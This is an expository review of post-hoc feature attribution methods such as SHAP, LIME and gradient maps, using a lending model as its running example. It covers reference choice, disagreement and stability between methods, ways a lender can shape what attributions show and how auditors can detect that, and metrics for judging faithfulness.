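| (0,1), late payments only | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Late payments now contribute zero, but both calculations are correct. Each applies the same formula, and each pair of contributions sums to the correct difference in score. The original calculation compares this applicant with someone who has neither problem, while the new one compares the applicant with another late payer. Late payments still affect the score, since 3 of the 5 points for debt come from the joint term, which applies only because the applicant pays late.

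When the reference is a population, the attributions depend on who is in it. If half the people are (0,0) and half are (0,1), averaging the two rows gives 4.25 for debt and 1.25 for late payments. As the share of late payers in the reference grows, the attribution to late payments shrinks, although the model has not changed.

Even the signs of attributions can change when the reference changes. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a model that simply adds four numbers, with inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a reference of all zeros, the contributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random points with values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, so the input of 4 goes from the largest contribution to the smallest in absolute size. Both lists are correct, because 4 is high compared with 0 and slightly low compared with an average of about 5.

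Zero was a natural reference there only because the model was a plain sum. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, so the choice between zeros, means and medians can fundamentally change the attributions. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, by asking "why this outcome rather than that one?" On this view, which *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) shares, a refused applicant who asks why others succeeded should be compared with accepted applicants, because a comparison with the whole training set would answer a different question.

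According to *RelShap*, using the training data instead of the full dataset as the reference makes a negligible difference to attributions, as long as the two have similar distributions. A reference with a different distribution can change the attributions even when the arithmetic is correct. If letters leave out the reference, people may compare attributions that were calculated against different ones.

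### A different attribution method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

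Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The last two compare the order of features the user selects.

They then compared six methods on data about defendants, credit applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple people. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches of the image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

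The results for defendants and credit applicants suggest that some of the disagreement is legitimate. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But neither gradient-only method agreed with either of the other two.

This pattern can be expected even from a very simple model. Take Risk = 3a + b, an applicant with a = 1 and b = 10, and a reference of (0,0). The gradient gives 3 to a and 1 to b, the points that one more unit of each would add. Integrated Gradients gives 3 to a and 10 to b, the points each feature has added compared with the reference. The methods rank the features in opposite orders, and both are correct. Krishna and colleagues found the same pattern with logistic regression, which is nearly as simple, so the complexity of the black box cannot be the only cause.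 But if two programs meant to compute the same Shapley values for the same reference disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations each to learn how people choose between conflicting ones. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, 67 percent of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input 7 percent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Nearly a quarter of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

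None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky if the model has an unexpected flaw, because the explanation that reveals the flaw will look like the wrong one. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two would try to measure faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups, 12 of the 14 people, and report that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do.

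### A slightly different input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations, and introduced what Conti and colleagues call the first formal stability measure for explanations of single predictions. It is the *local Lipschitz* estimate, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

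L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for the input x, the bars measure distance, and z ranges over all inputs within a small distance of x. A value of 10 means some small alteration moved the explanation ten times as far as it moved the input. Small alterations make little sense for features such as the type of criminal charge, so for such data they compared each case with its neighbours in the test set.

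In tests from 2018, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. On handwritten digits, small alterations changed the explanations from every method tested, and LIME's changed most. In another test, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog moved the network's probability for the dog's breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but changed the map of gradients dramatically.

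Both maps could be correct, even though they differ. The function f(x) = |x| has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. Its outputs at x = −0.01 and x = 0.01 are identical, but a gradient method that gave −1 for the first and +1 for the second would be right both times. The map of the dog may likewise have been an accurate description of a very uneven function, although it would be little use to someone who wanted to know which parts of a dog the network recognises.

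In the lending model, a faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. Suppose D is 1 for anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of their income. An applicant with late payments and debts of 39.9 percent has a risk of 1, all of it from late payments. At 40.1 percent, the risk is 6, with 3.5 from debt and 2.5 from late payments. The attributions change by about 3.8 when the debt ratio changes by 0.2 percentage points, so L is at least 19. This lower bound grows without limit as the applicants being compared get closer to the line. But an explanation that stayed the same across the line would be wrong on at least one side of it.

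The measure can also favour one correct method over another. For Risk = 3a + b, a fit like LIME's has coefficients of 3 and 1 everywhere, so L is 0. Shapley values depend on how far the applicant is from the reference, so they change with the input and L is 3. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognise that no single value is ideal. They think the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model isn't. An engineer looking for bugs needs to see the erratic behaviour, whereas a scientist studying the underlying phenomenon should concentrate on features that the model uses consistently.

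A paraphrase is the text equivalent of a small alteration. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced about a fifth of the words in film reviews with synonyms. They used SHAP to explain how BERT, a language model from 2018, classified each review as positive or negative. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of reviews with the same label, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. On the test reviews, the score fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 after paraphrasing, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.021). It also fell for the two other language models they tested.

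The result is hard to interpret because the score compares different reviews that share a label, not each review with its own paraphrase. A review that praises the acting should not have the same attributions as one that praises the music, which may be why the score was close to zero even before the paraphrasing. A synonym can also be weaker or stronger than the original word, and then the attribution should change.

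### A retrained model of equal accuracy

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured how much explanations depend on randomness in training. A neural network starts from random weights, sees the training examples in a random order, and often uses dropout, which switches off random units at each step. For each of five datasets, they trained pools of 100 networks that differed in only one of these ways, and another pool that differed in all three. They then compared the features that an attribution method ranked highest in pairs of networks that had nearly equal accuracy and gave the same answer for the same input.

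On the three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the order of the examples or the dropout. The effects of these sources of randomness differed less on the two image datasets. Apicella and colleagues found similar patterns with four attribution methods. They warn that different attributions do not prove that two networks work differently inside.

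Hwang and colleagues separately varied the random seeds for training and for SHAP's sampling. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on small datasets, but less on large ones.

Attributions can differ between retrained models without being wrong, because each can be faithful to its own model. A lender that retrains its model every month might refuse the same person in March and April for different reasons, and the letters explaining the two refusals could both be accurate. They would still be a poor guide for an applicant who spent March fixing the problem named in the first letter.

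In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) varied both the model and the attribution method. They used three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. They first trained only the last layer of each network, then *fine-tuned* the whole network. Two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, used gradients to highlight the regions of the X-ray that mattered. The researchers measured how much the regions highlighted before fine-tuning overlapped with those highlighted after it, on 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages. An overlap of 1 means that the regions were identical.

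| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The network with the most stable explanations is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method.

The reversal is less solid than it looks in the table. ResNet50V2 ranks last under both methods, so only the top two networks swap places. The averages also give extra weight to rare conditions, so tuberculosis has 53 percent of the weight with only 4 percent of the test images. Without that category, DenseNet201 would be slightly ahead under LayerCAM too. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which the researchers class as negligible. In their figures for each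 category, the top two networks swap places only for pneumonia and keep the same order for the other four categories.

The sizes of the scores are better evidence for their conclusion. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.72 with LayerCAM and 0.40 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's was about 0.82 with both. A hospital that tested InceptionV3 with one method would learn little about its overlap with the other. But fine-tuning is meant to change a network, so a low overlap may accurately reflect that change.

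### What the remedies gain and lose

Any remedy for instability has to make explanations stable without making them wrong. A method that always gave debt 5 points and late payments 2 would score perfectly on every measure above, whatever the model did. Conti and colleagues note that their own measure can reach its maximum for completely unfaithful attributions. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanation methods on simple models whose true attributions could be read directly. LIME appeared to be the least stable method tested and also the most accurate.

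Averaging over more samples is a sound way to reduce random error in the explainer, and it requires only more computing time. One of Hwang and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours for 9,000 cases on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case, so ten reruns for one refused applicant would take less than two minutes. They also tried replacing the random people in the reference with a few typical profiles, computed by a clustering method. The explanations varied less from run to run but could differ sharply from those based on the full training data, so some of the stability came from comparing each case with a different reference.

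An average can also hide how much the runs differed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes a study in which LIME highlighted different parts of the same image each time it ran, and the researchers proposed a combined picture to make the differences less noticeable. Averaging over retrained models is riskier. If half the models give feature A 2 points and B none, and the other half do the opposite, the average gives each feature 1 point, which is true of no model. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the spread alongside the average, or how often each feature ranks near the top. For a refusal letter, though, only the model that made the decision is relevant.

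Some methods average over slightly altered copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the explanation can then change, for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features:

L ≤ G / 2σ

G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the size of the alterations, so doubling σ halves the limit. But larger alterations make the explanation less specific to the applicant. Near the 40 percent debt line, the explanation would blend the model's behaviour on both sides and describe neither accurately.

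Another approach is to train the model differently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between attribution methods part of the training objective, so the developer can choose how much disagreement to accept. This may spare users from having to choose between conflicting attributions, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the effect of changing a feature. Self-explaining networks compute their own coefficients for each input, and their explanations were consistently more stable than those of LIME and SHAP in tests reported by *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). A lender with a wrapped model would have to retrain or replace its black box to use either approach.

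Certified methods prove that an explanation is stable, rather than measuring how much it changes on average. Conti and colleagues describe one from 2023 by Xue, Alur and Wong, in which an explanation marks each feature as relevant or not. The explanation is stable if adding more features to the marked ones would not change the prediction. If the lender refuses anyone with 2 or more points, marking only high debt is stable, because high debt is enough for a refusal. The proof guarantees that the decision would stay the same, but it doesn't show how many points each feature contributed. The method also relies on smoothing, so if smoothing alters the model's predictions, the guarantee applies to the smoothed model and not to the original black box.

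## Can the provider of a model shape what its attributions show?

A lender that explains its own refusals chooses the model, the attribution method and the reference. It also has an interest in the result, because a refused applicant could use a revealing explanation as evidence of discrimination. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this an *adversarial* context, one where the people who give and receive the explanation want different things. Engineers debugging their own model are in a *cooperative* context and have no reason to produce a misleading explanation. Bordt and colleagues consider attributions useful in cooperative contexts but pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones.

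### What real cases leave open

Many attribution methods rerun the model on off-data inputs, where its answers affect no real applicant. Suppose that everyone with high debt (D) lives in a certain neighbourhood (N) and nobody else does. Applicants with both features have a risk of 6, and applicants with neither have a risk of 0. Three different models could produce exactly these scores. With an applicant who has neither feature as the reference, their Shapley values are:

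| Model | Risk with D only | Risk with N only | Contribution of D | Contribution of N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6D | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6DN | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6N | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The two risk columns describe people who do not exist, yet they determine the split:

φ_D = 3 + ½ ( f(D only) − f(N only) )

The real applicants determine only that the total is 6. An auditor who compared the three models on every application in the lender's files would find no difference.

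Each attribution here describes its formula correctly. But a black box doesn't have to follow one simple formula everywhere, and its outputs for off-data inputs may follow a pattern unrelated to how it treats real people. An attribution that relies on those outputs partly describes behaviour that no applicant will encounter. LIME's altered copies create the same problem. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) recounts research showing that biased models can have harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

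Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that this risk is built into post-hoc explanation, and that such methods therefore cannot certify that a model reasons about different groups in the same way. Their formal argument concerns what observational data can establish without causal assumptions. The example above fits this argument because data from real applicants could not distinguish 6D from 6N, however many applicants there were. An auditor who could query the model about a made-up applicant with high debt and a different address could tell them apart.

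### Choices that need no tampering

A provider can also influence attributions through ordinary choices. Bordt and colleagues list the attribution method, its settings, the model and the reference. In one example, they applied four methods to the same model's prediction of one person's income. SHAP attributed a large contribution to age, while DiCE, which searches for altered cases that would get a different prediction, attributed the largest to capital gains. LIME's results depend on how many altered copies it makes and how it weights them. Changing the reference can remove a reason from a letter.

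The choice of model can change the attributions even when the predictions hardly change. On a dataset of diabetes patients, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model that was 71 percent accurate and a random forest that was 74 percent accurate. The models made the same prediction 94 percent of the time, but even when they did, their SHAP explanations could be quite different.

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, studied what happens if someone selects a model for its explanation. They trained a random forest on each of 23 datasets and noted which feature had the largest average SHAP value. They then trained many alternatives automatically, kept only those that were more accurate than the forest, and checked whether that feature was still among the top three. It was in the top three for every model they kept on about a third of the datasets, and for almost none of them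 on a similar share. The difference depends on how much information the features share, since shifting credit away from a useful feature lowers accuracy unless another feature carries the same information.

A lender's letters can still be accurate about the selected model if the lender really uses it, so the selection misleads most when someone presents the attribution as a fact about the world. In a heart disease dataset, several models more accurate than the random forest reversed the apparent effect of height, so an analyst could have published whichever direction they preferred. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

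The provider also chooses how to prepare the data, which can change the attributions. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) predicted the incomes of people in Virginia, grouping their ages into ranges in different ways and retraining the model for each grouping. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's SHAP rankings. Where it had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Age generally counted for more when the ranges were narrower. This is partly what a faithful explanation should show, because broader ranges give the model less information about age.

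*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) kept the model fixed, so retraining could not have caused any change. A random forest predicted whether 120 people in US census data earned over $50,000, and Patel grouped their ages in six ways before the model received them. Patel notes that this design cannot separate the effect of describing age differently from that of giving the model a different input. To rule out sampling noise, Patel also measured how much the attributions changed when the same explainer ran again. SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than this noise under all six groupings, and LIME's under two. But the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same. On this evidence, grouping ages would rarely change the reasons in a letter that lists the top three features, though it could push a contribution across a threshold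 in a transparent layer. The study covers only one dataset and one model.

### Why the applicant cannot contest the choice

To challenge an attribution, an applicant would have to show that it is wrong. Bordt and colleagues argue that this is usually impossible, because attribution methods measure different things and no standard determines which one the lender should have used. They compare the problem to asking which of two ways of clustering data is more correct. The applicant also sees only one explanation, usually only once. Someone who dealt with the lender for years might catch an error and stop trusting the lender, which would give it a reason to be accurate, but a refused applicant cannot exert that pressure.

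The argument is weaker if someone other than the lender makes the choices. If a regulator fixed the attribution method and the reference in advance, a given model would have one correct set of Shapley values, and an auditor could recompute them. But the lender would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that even an examiner with the source code and training data would struggle to argue that a lender should have picked a different, equally accurate network.

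They also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates across groups. *XAudit* (2022) partly counters this argument, since explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed in its experiments. However, it leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future work, and incorrect explanations are the main worry when the provider has something to hide.

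Applicants could instead pool their letters and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied this approach in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) for explanations that, like LIME's, describe the model within a small region around each person. Checking such an explanation requires the model's decisions about other people in the same region. Suppose each of 20 independent features splits the population in half, and an explanation covers only people who fall in the applicant's half on every feature. The region then contains one person in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so among a million other applicants, only about one would be expected to fall in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases required becomes impractically large as regions shrink, and concluded that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their result does not cover Shapley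 values, which have no clear region of this kind.

### Detecting and repairing misleading explanations

Carmichael and Scheirer developed a defence for an auditor who can see only the model's decisions. It looks for answers to artificial inputs that don't fit the model's answers to similar real cases:

1. The auditor collects realistic cases and records the model's decision on each.
2. For any new input, software finds the nearest of these cases and measures how far away those with the same decision are (d_same) and how far away those with a different decision are (d_other).
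3. It scores the input as d_other / (d_other + d_same). If the distances are 1 for the same decision and 3 for a different one, the score is 0.75. If they are the other way round, it is 0.25, which suggests an anomaly.
4. It compares the scores of real cases with those of the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. If low scores are much more common among the artificial inputs, it flags the model.

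The software repairs an explanation by discarding artificial inputs with low scores and generating replacements until it has enough. LIME or SHAP then runs as usual on the remaining inputs.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on data about defendants, German credit applicants and crime in US communities. Every model based its real decisions on one sensitive feature, such as race or gender. For each explainer, three models did so openly and five had misleading explanations. The method can separate the two groups perfectly with either explainer, but the margin is much wider with SHAP. With SHAP, the open models had anomaly measures of up to 0.00 and the misleading ones started at 0.12, so any threshold in between would work. With LIME, the open models reached 0.11 and the misleading ones again started at 0.12. That gap is about as large as the variation between repeated trials, so an auditor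 who had to set the threshold in advance could easily set it wrong. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute SHAP's advantage to its more realistic artificial inputs.

The repairs mostly worked for both explainers. For one model of the defendant data, a score for how highly LIME ranked the feature the model actually used had fallen from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair restored it to 0.31. On German credit, SHAP's score had fallen from 0.24 to 0.12, and the repair raised it to 0.27. In one LIME test on the crime data, the repair moved the sensitive feature up only to second place. The tests used models with a single, extreme bias, so they give little evidence about a model in which race has a small influence among many other factors. Carmichael and Scheirer also did not consider models that mislead only some of the time.

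### Other defences and the access they need

Sarpong and Commey recommend keeping an explainer's queries close to real data. The conditioning version of SHAP does this, but it sometimes credits features that the model ignores. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) instead tested combinations of LIME and SHAP, and found that some detected bias substantially better than the original methods.

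A provider might also compute the explanation from a different model than the one that made the decision. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with cryptography. The lender first publishes a *commitment*, a string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a LIME explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof* that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The proof discloses nothing else about the weights. The lender and the customer each supply part of the random number that determines LIME's altered copies of the input, so the lender cannot pick a convenient sample.

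For small neural networks (two layers of 16 units) and standard LIME with 300 altered copies, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. The random forests in the study had five or six trees, far fewer than the several thousand in the lender's model. The proof guarantees that the explanation was calculated correctly, but the explanation can still be misleading. Yadav and colleagues point out that the proof cannot detect a model trained to have innocuous explanations.

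Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can detect selective reporting by training a range of plausible models on the same data and plotting their attributions. A reported attribution at the extreme of the plotted values would suggest that someone had searched for it, but would not prove it, since the reviewer might have left out reasonable models.

| Defence | What it can detect or prevent | Access needed |
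| --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly detection (Carmichael and Scheirer) | Suspicious answers to artificial inputs | Queries and the auditor's own realistic data |
| Combined LIME and SHAP (Chauhan and colleagues) | Hidden bias | Queries and some data for the reference |
| ExpProof (Yadav and colleagues) | A swapped model or a miscalculated explanation | The commitment and the proofs; the weights stay secret |
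| Range of plausible models (Sharma and colleagues) | A model selected for its explanation | The raw data |

An applicant who has only a letter cannot use any of these defences. Hwang, Bell and colleagues add that audits should cover data preparation, which requires access to the provider's records of how it transformed the features.

### Interpretable models from an interested provider

A built-in explanation always matches the model's arithmetic and does not depend on off-data inputs, but the provider still decides which model to build. In the example with debt and neighbourhood, a lender could publish either 6D or 6N, and both would refuse the same people. It could also leave out religion and use a neighbourhood that predicts it. The lender would then cite the neighbourhood truthfully in its letter, but the formula would affect the religious group in much the same way as one that used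 religion openly. Publishing the formula at least lets critics see the neighbourhood term and ask why it is there.

An interpretable model can also be kept private. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) presents FaithfulDefense, a method that gives a completely faithful explanation for each decision while making it harder for outsiders to reconstruct the model. A company might want this to protect its intellectual property. An applicant who is refused learns the true reason for that decision but cannot examine the rest of the model, and has to trust that the explanation came from it.

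Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be more robust and harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations. In 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this with a provider whose interests conflicted with the recipient's.

### False confidence from a readable layer

When a provider has a stake in what its attributions show, a transparent layer may make them more convincing without making them more reliable. Suppose the lender picks the reference that puts debt at the top of the list. An outside firm could check every letter against the attributions and the reason-code table and truthfully report no errors. The lender could then advertise that result, even though the check would have succeeded with any other reference.

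Bordt and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations may lead people to believe that a decision was "justified" or "objective" when it was not. They infer this from the provider's freedom of choice and did not test it on readers, so the size of the effect is unknown. A lender could reduce the risk by stating in the letter which method and reference it used. Applicants would then know that the lender had made a choice, but not what the other options would have shown.

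## How do evaluators measure faithfulness when the true explanation is unknown?

An auditor cannot check the lender's attributions against correct answers, because no one knows how much each feature matters to the black box. Evaluators therefore treat an explanation as a prediction about the model. They change some features of the input, rerun the model, and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Researchers have built many metrics on this idea, and these often give conflicting results.

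### Five common metrics

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the risk behind a refusal. Let φ be the attributions, and let R be the set of features that an explanation lists as important, usually the few with the highest attributions. Shanklin and colleagues give the formulas for the metrics below.

*Infidelity* tests the attributions as numbers:

INFD = E[ ( φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )² ]

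Here I is a random change to the input, φ·I is the change in score that the attributions predict, and the inner bracket is the actual change in score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* test only the choice of features:

COMP = s(x) − s(x without R)

SUFF = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when the evaluator removes the named features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the evaluator removes everything else, so lower is better. Both metrics come from research on text, where an evaluator can delete words. On a loan application, the evaluator has to replace each removed value with another, such as the reference's. A good sufficiency score therefore covers only the replacement values tested, which makes it much weaker than a proof of sufficiency,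 which covers every permitted change to the other features.

The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) and the *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) use random noise instead of removal:

PGI = E[ |s(x) − s(x′)| ], where x′ has noise in the k top-ranked features

PGU = E[ |s(x) − s(x′)| ], where x′ has noise in all the other features

A good explanation should have a large PGI and a small PGU. Evaluators often repeat the calculation for several values of k and combine the results.

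### The same two explanations in opposite order

The applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' example has a short credit history and high credit use, which add 4 to the log-odds only in combination. Delinquency and inquiries add 3 and 2.5 on their own, for a total of 9.5. Suppose a letter has room for one reason, and the evaluator replaces removed features with values that add nothing to the log-odds.

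| Reason named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only it | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delinquency | 6.5 | 3 | 3 | 6.5 |
| High credit use | 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 9.5 |

High credit use does best on comprehensiveness because removing it takes away all 4 joint points. Delinquency does best on sufficiency because high credit use adds nothing by itself. Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity can also conflict with each of these metrics, even for a model whose score never falls when a feature switches on.

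Infidelity can rank the same attributions in the opposite order if the evaluator changes the input in a different way. The table below compares three attributions for the two-feature lending model, Risk = 2D + L + 3DL: the Shapley values, the LIME-style fit and the effect of removing each feature alone. In each pair of numbers, debt comes first.

| Attribution | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing both together |
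| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values (3.5 and 2.5) | 2.25 | 0 |
| LIME-style fit (4 and 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Single-removal effects (5 and 4) | 0 | 9 |

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that, for any choice of changes to the input, some attribution method gets the best possible score because it minimises exactly the error being measured. LIME scores best when the changes are normally distributed noise, the gradient when the noise is very small, and SHAP when features are swapped for their averages with a suitable weighting. A high score may therefore show only that the evaluator and the explainer altered the input in the same way.

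### Strange inputs

The formulas in these examples give a sensible score for any input, but a trained model may not. If an evaluator sets an applicant's total debt to zero but leaves monthly debt payments of $900 on the form, they create an off-data input. If the score then drops, the evaluator cannot tell whether it dropped because debt was important or because the input was strange.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy an image classifier can lose because it was not trained on images with missing pixels. Their classifier correctly labelled 76.68 percent of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Removing the pixels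 therefore lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points with retraining, compared with 76 without it.

This effect can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features without retraining the model, which made those features look important.

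More realistic replacement values help, but they are hard to generate. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) generated altered inputs that preserved the correlations between features. This reduced the number of unlikely combinations but still often produced negative values for census variables that cannot be negative. The paper also points out that someone testing a model's robustness may want unusual inputs. Whether altered inputs are suitable therefore depends on the question being asked.

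Some remedies adjust the score or the model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists a metric that divides the change in output by the size of the change in input, so large changes to the input count for less. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) traces part of the distortion to poor calibration, meaning that a model's predicted probabilities do not match how often it is right.

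### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every case in the training and test data.
2. In each case, replace a fixed share of the features, starting with the highest-ranked, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
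4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing random features. A steeper fall means a better attribution method.

On the artificial data, ROAR correctly showed no loss of accuracy until informative features started being removed. On three large photo datasets, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradients, did far better.

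The main objection is that the attributions explain the original model, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

The difference matters whenever features overlap. Suppose again that everyone with high debt lives in one neighbourhood and nobody else does, and that the lender's model uses only debt. If an evaluator removes either feature and retrains, the new model can use the other and lose no accuracy. An explanation that correctly names debt therefore gets the same score as one that wrongly names the neighbourhood. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more features and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy, which could reveal that a group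 of features is redundant but not which of them the lender's model used.

Retraining also lets the new model learn from the gaps themselves. If an attribution method tends to remove the upper part of bird photographs and the lower part of car photographs, the new model can identify the class from the shape of the gap. Its accuracy then stays high, and the attribution method gets an undeservedly poor score. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called ROAD that fills the gaps with noisy estimates of the missing pixels, so that the new model cannot detect where the gaps were.

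Blurring an attribution map can improve both its ROAR and ROAD scores without making it more informative about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred maps without using the photograph or the model, so the blurring could not have added information about how the model worked. One kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, and another improved them in 74 and 76. With blurred maps, the tests tend to remove solid patches, which destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71 percent when Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels at random, but 28 percent when they removed a random rectangle of the same area.

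Song and colleagues also give a counterexample that uses only two features and no images. Both features are random, and the correct answer always equals the first. One explainer selects the first feature for half of the models and the second for the other half. Replacing it with a rule that ignores the model and always selects the first feature improves the ROAR score, because removing that feature always removes all the useful information from the data.

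### Fine-tuning on random gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2024) keeps more of the original model. It fine-tunes a copy on inputs with random parts missing, so that the copy learns to handle gaps. Random gaps contain no hint about the right answer, and one copy can be used for every attribution method. The evaluator then removes a random selection of the features in an explanation, up to the share of the input removed during fine-tuning. If an input has 100 features and the limit is 10 percent, the evaluator removes at most 10 features at a time from an explanation containing 40. The score is the average fall in accuracy over these removals.

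To test the metric, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct order, from best to worst, they knew. They took an explanation from an established method and replaced more and more of it with noise, assuming that more noise makes it worse. The figures below show how well each metric recovered that order when the most important pixels were removed, for one image classifier on the CIFAR-100 photographs. A score of 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse.

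| Metric | Starting from SmoothGrad-Squared | Starting from Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal without retraining | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With Grad-CAM, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. When the evaluators instead kept the most important pixels and removed the others, all three metrics recovered the correct order perfectly. On a dataset of short texts with positive or negative sentiment, plain removal already produced the correct order, so fine-tuning could not improve the result. The main tests did not include tabular data.

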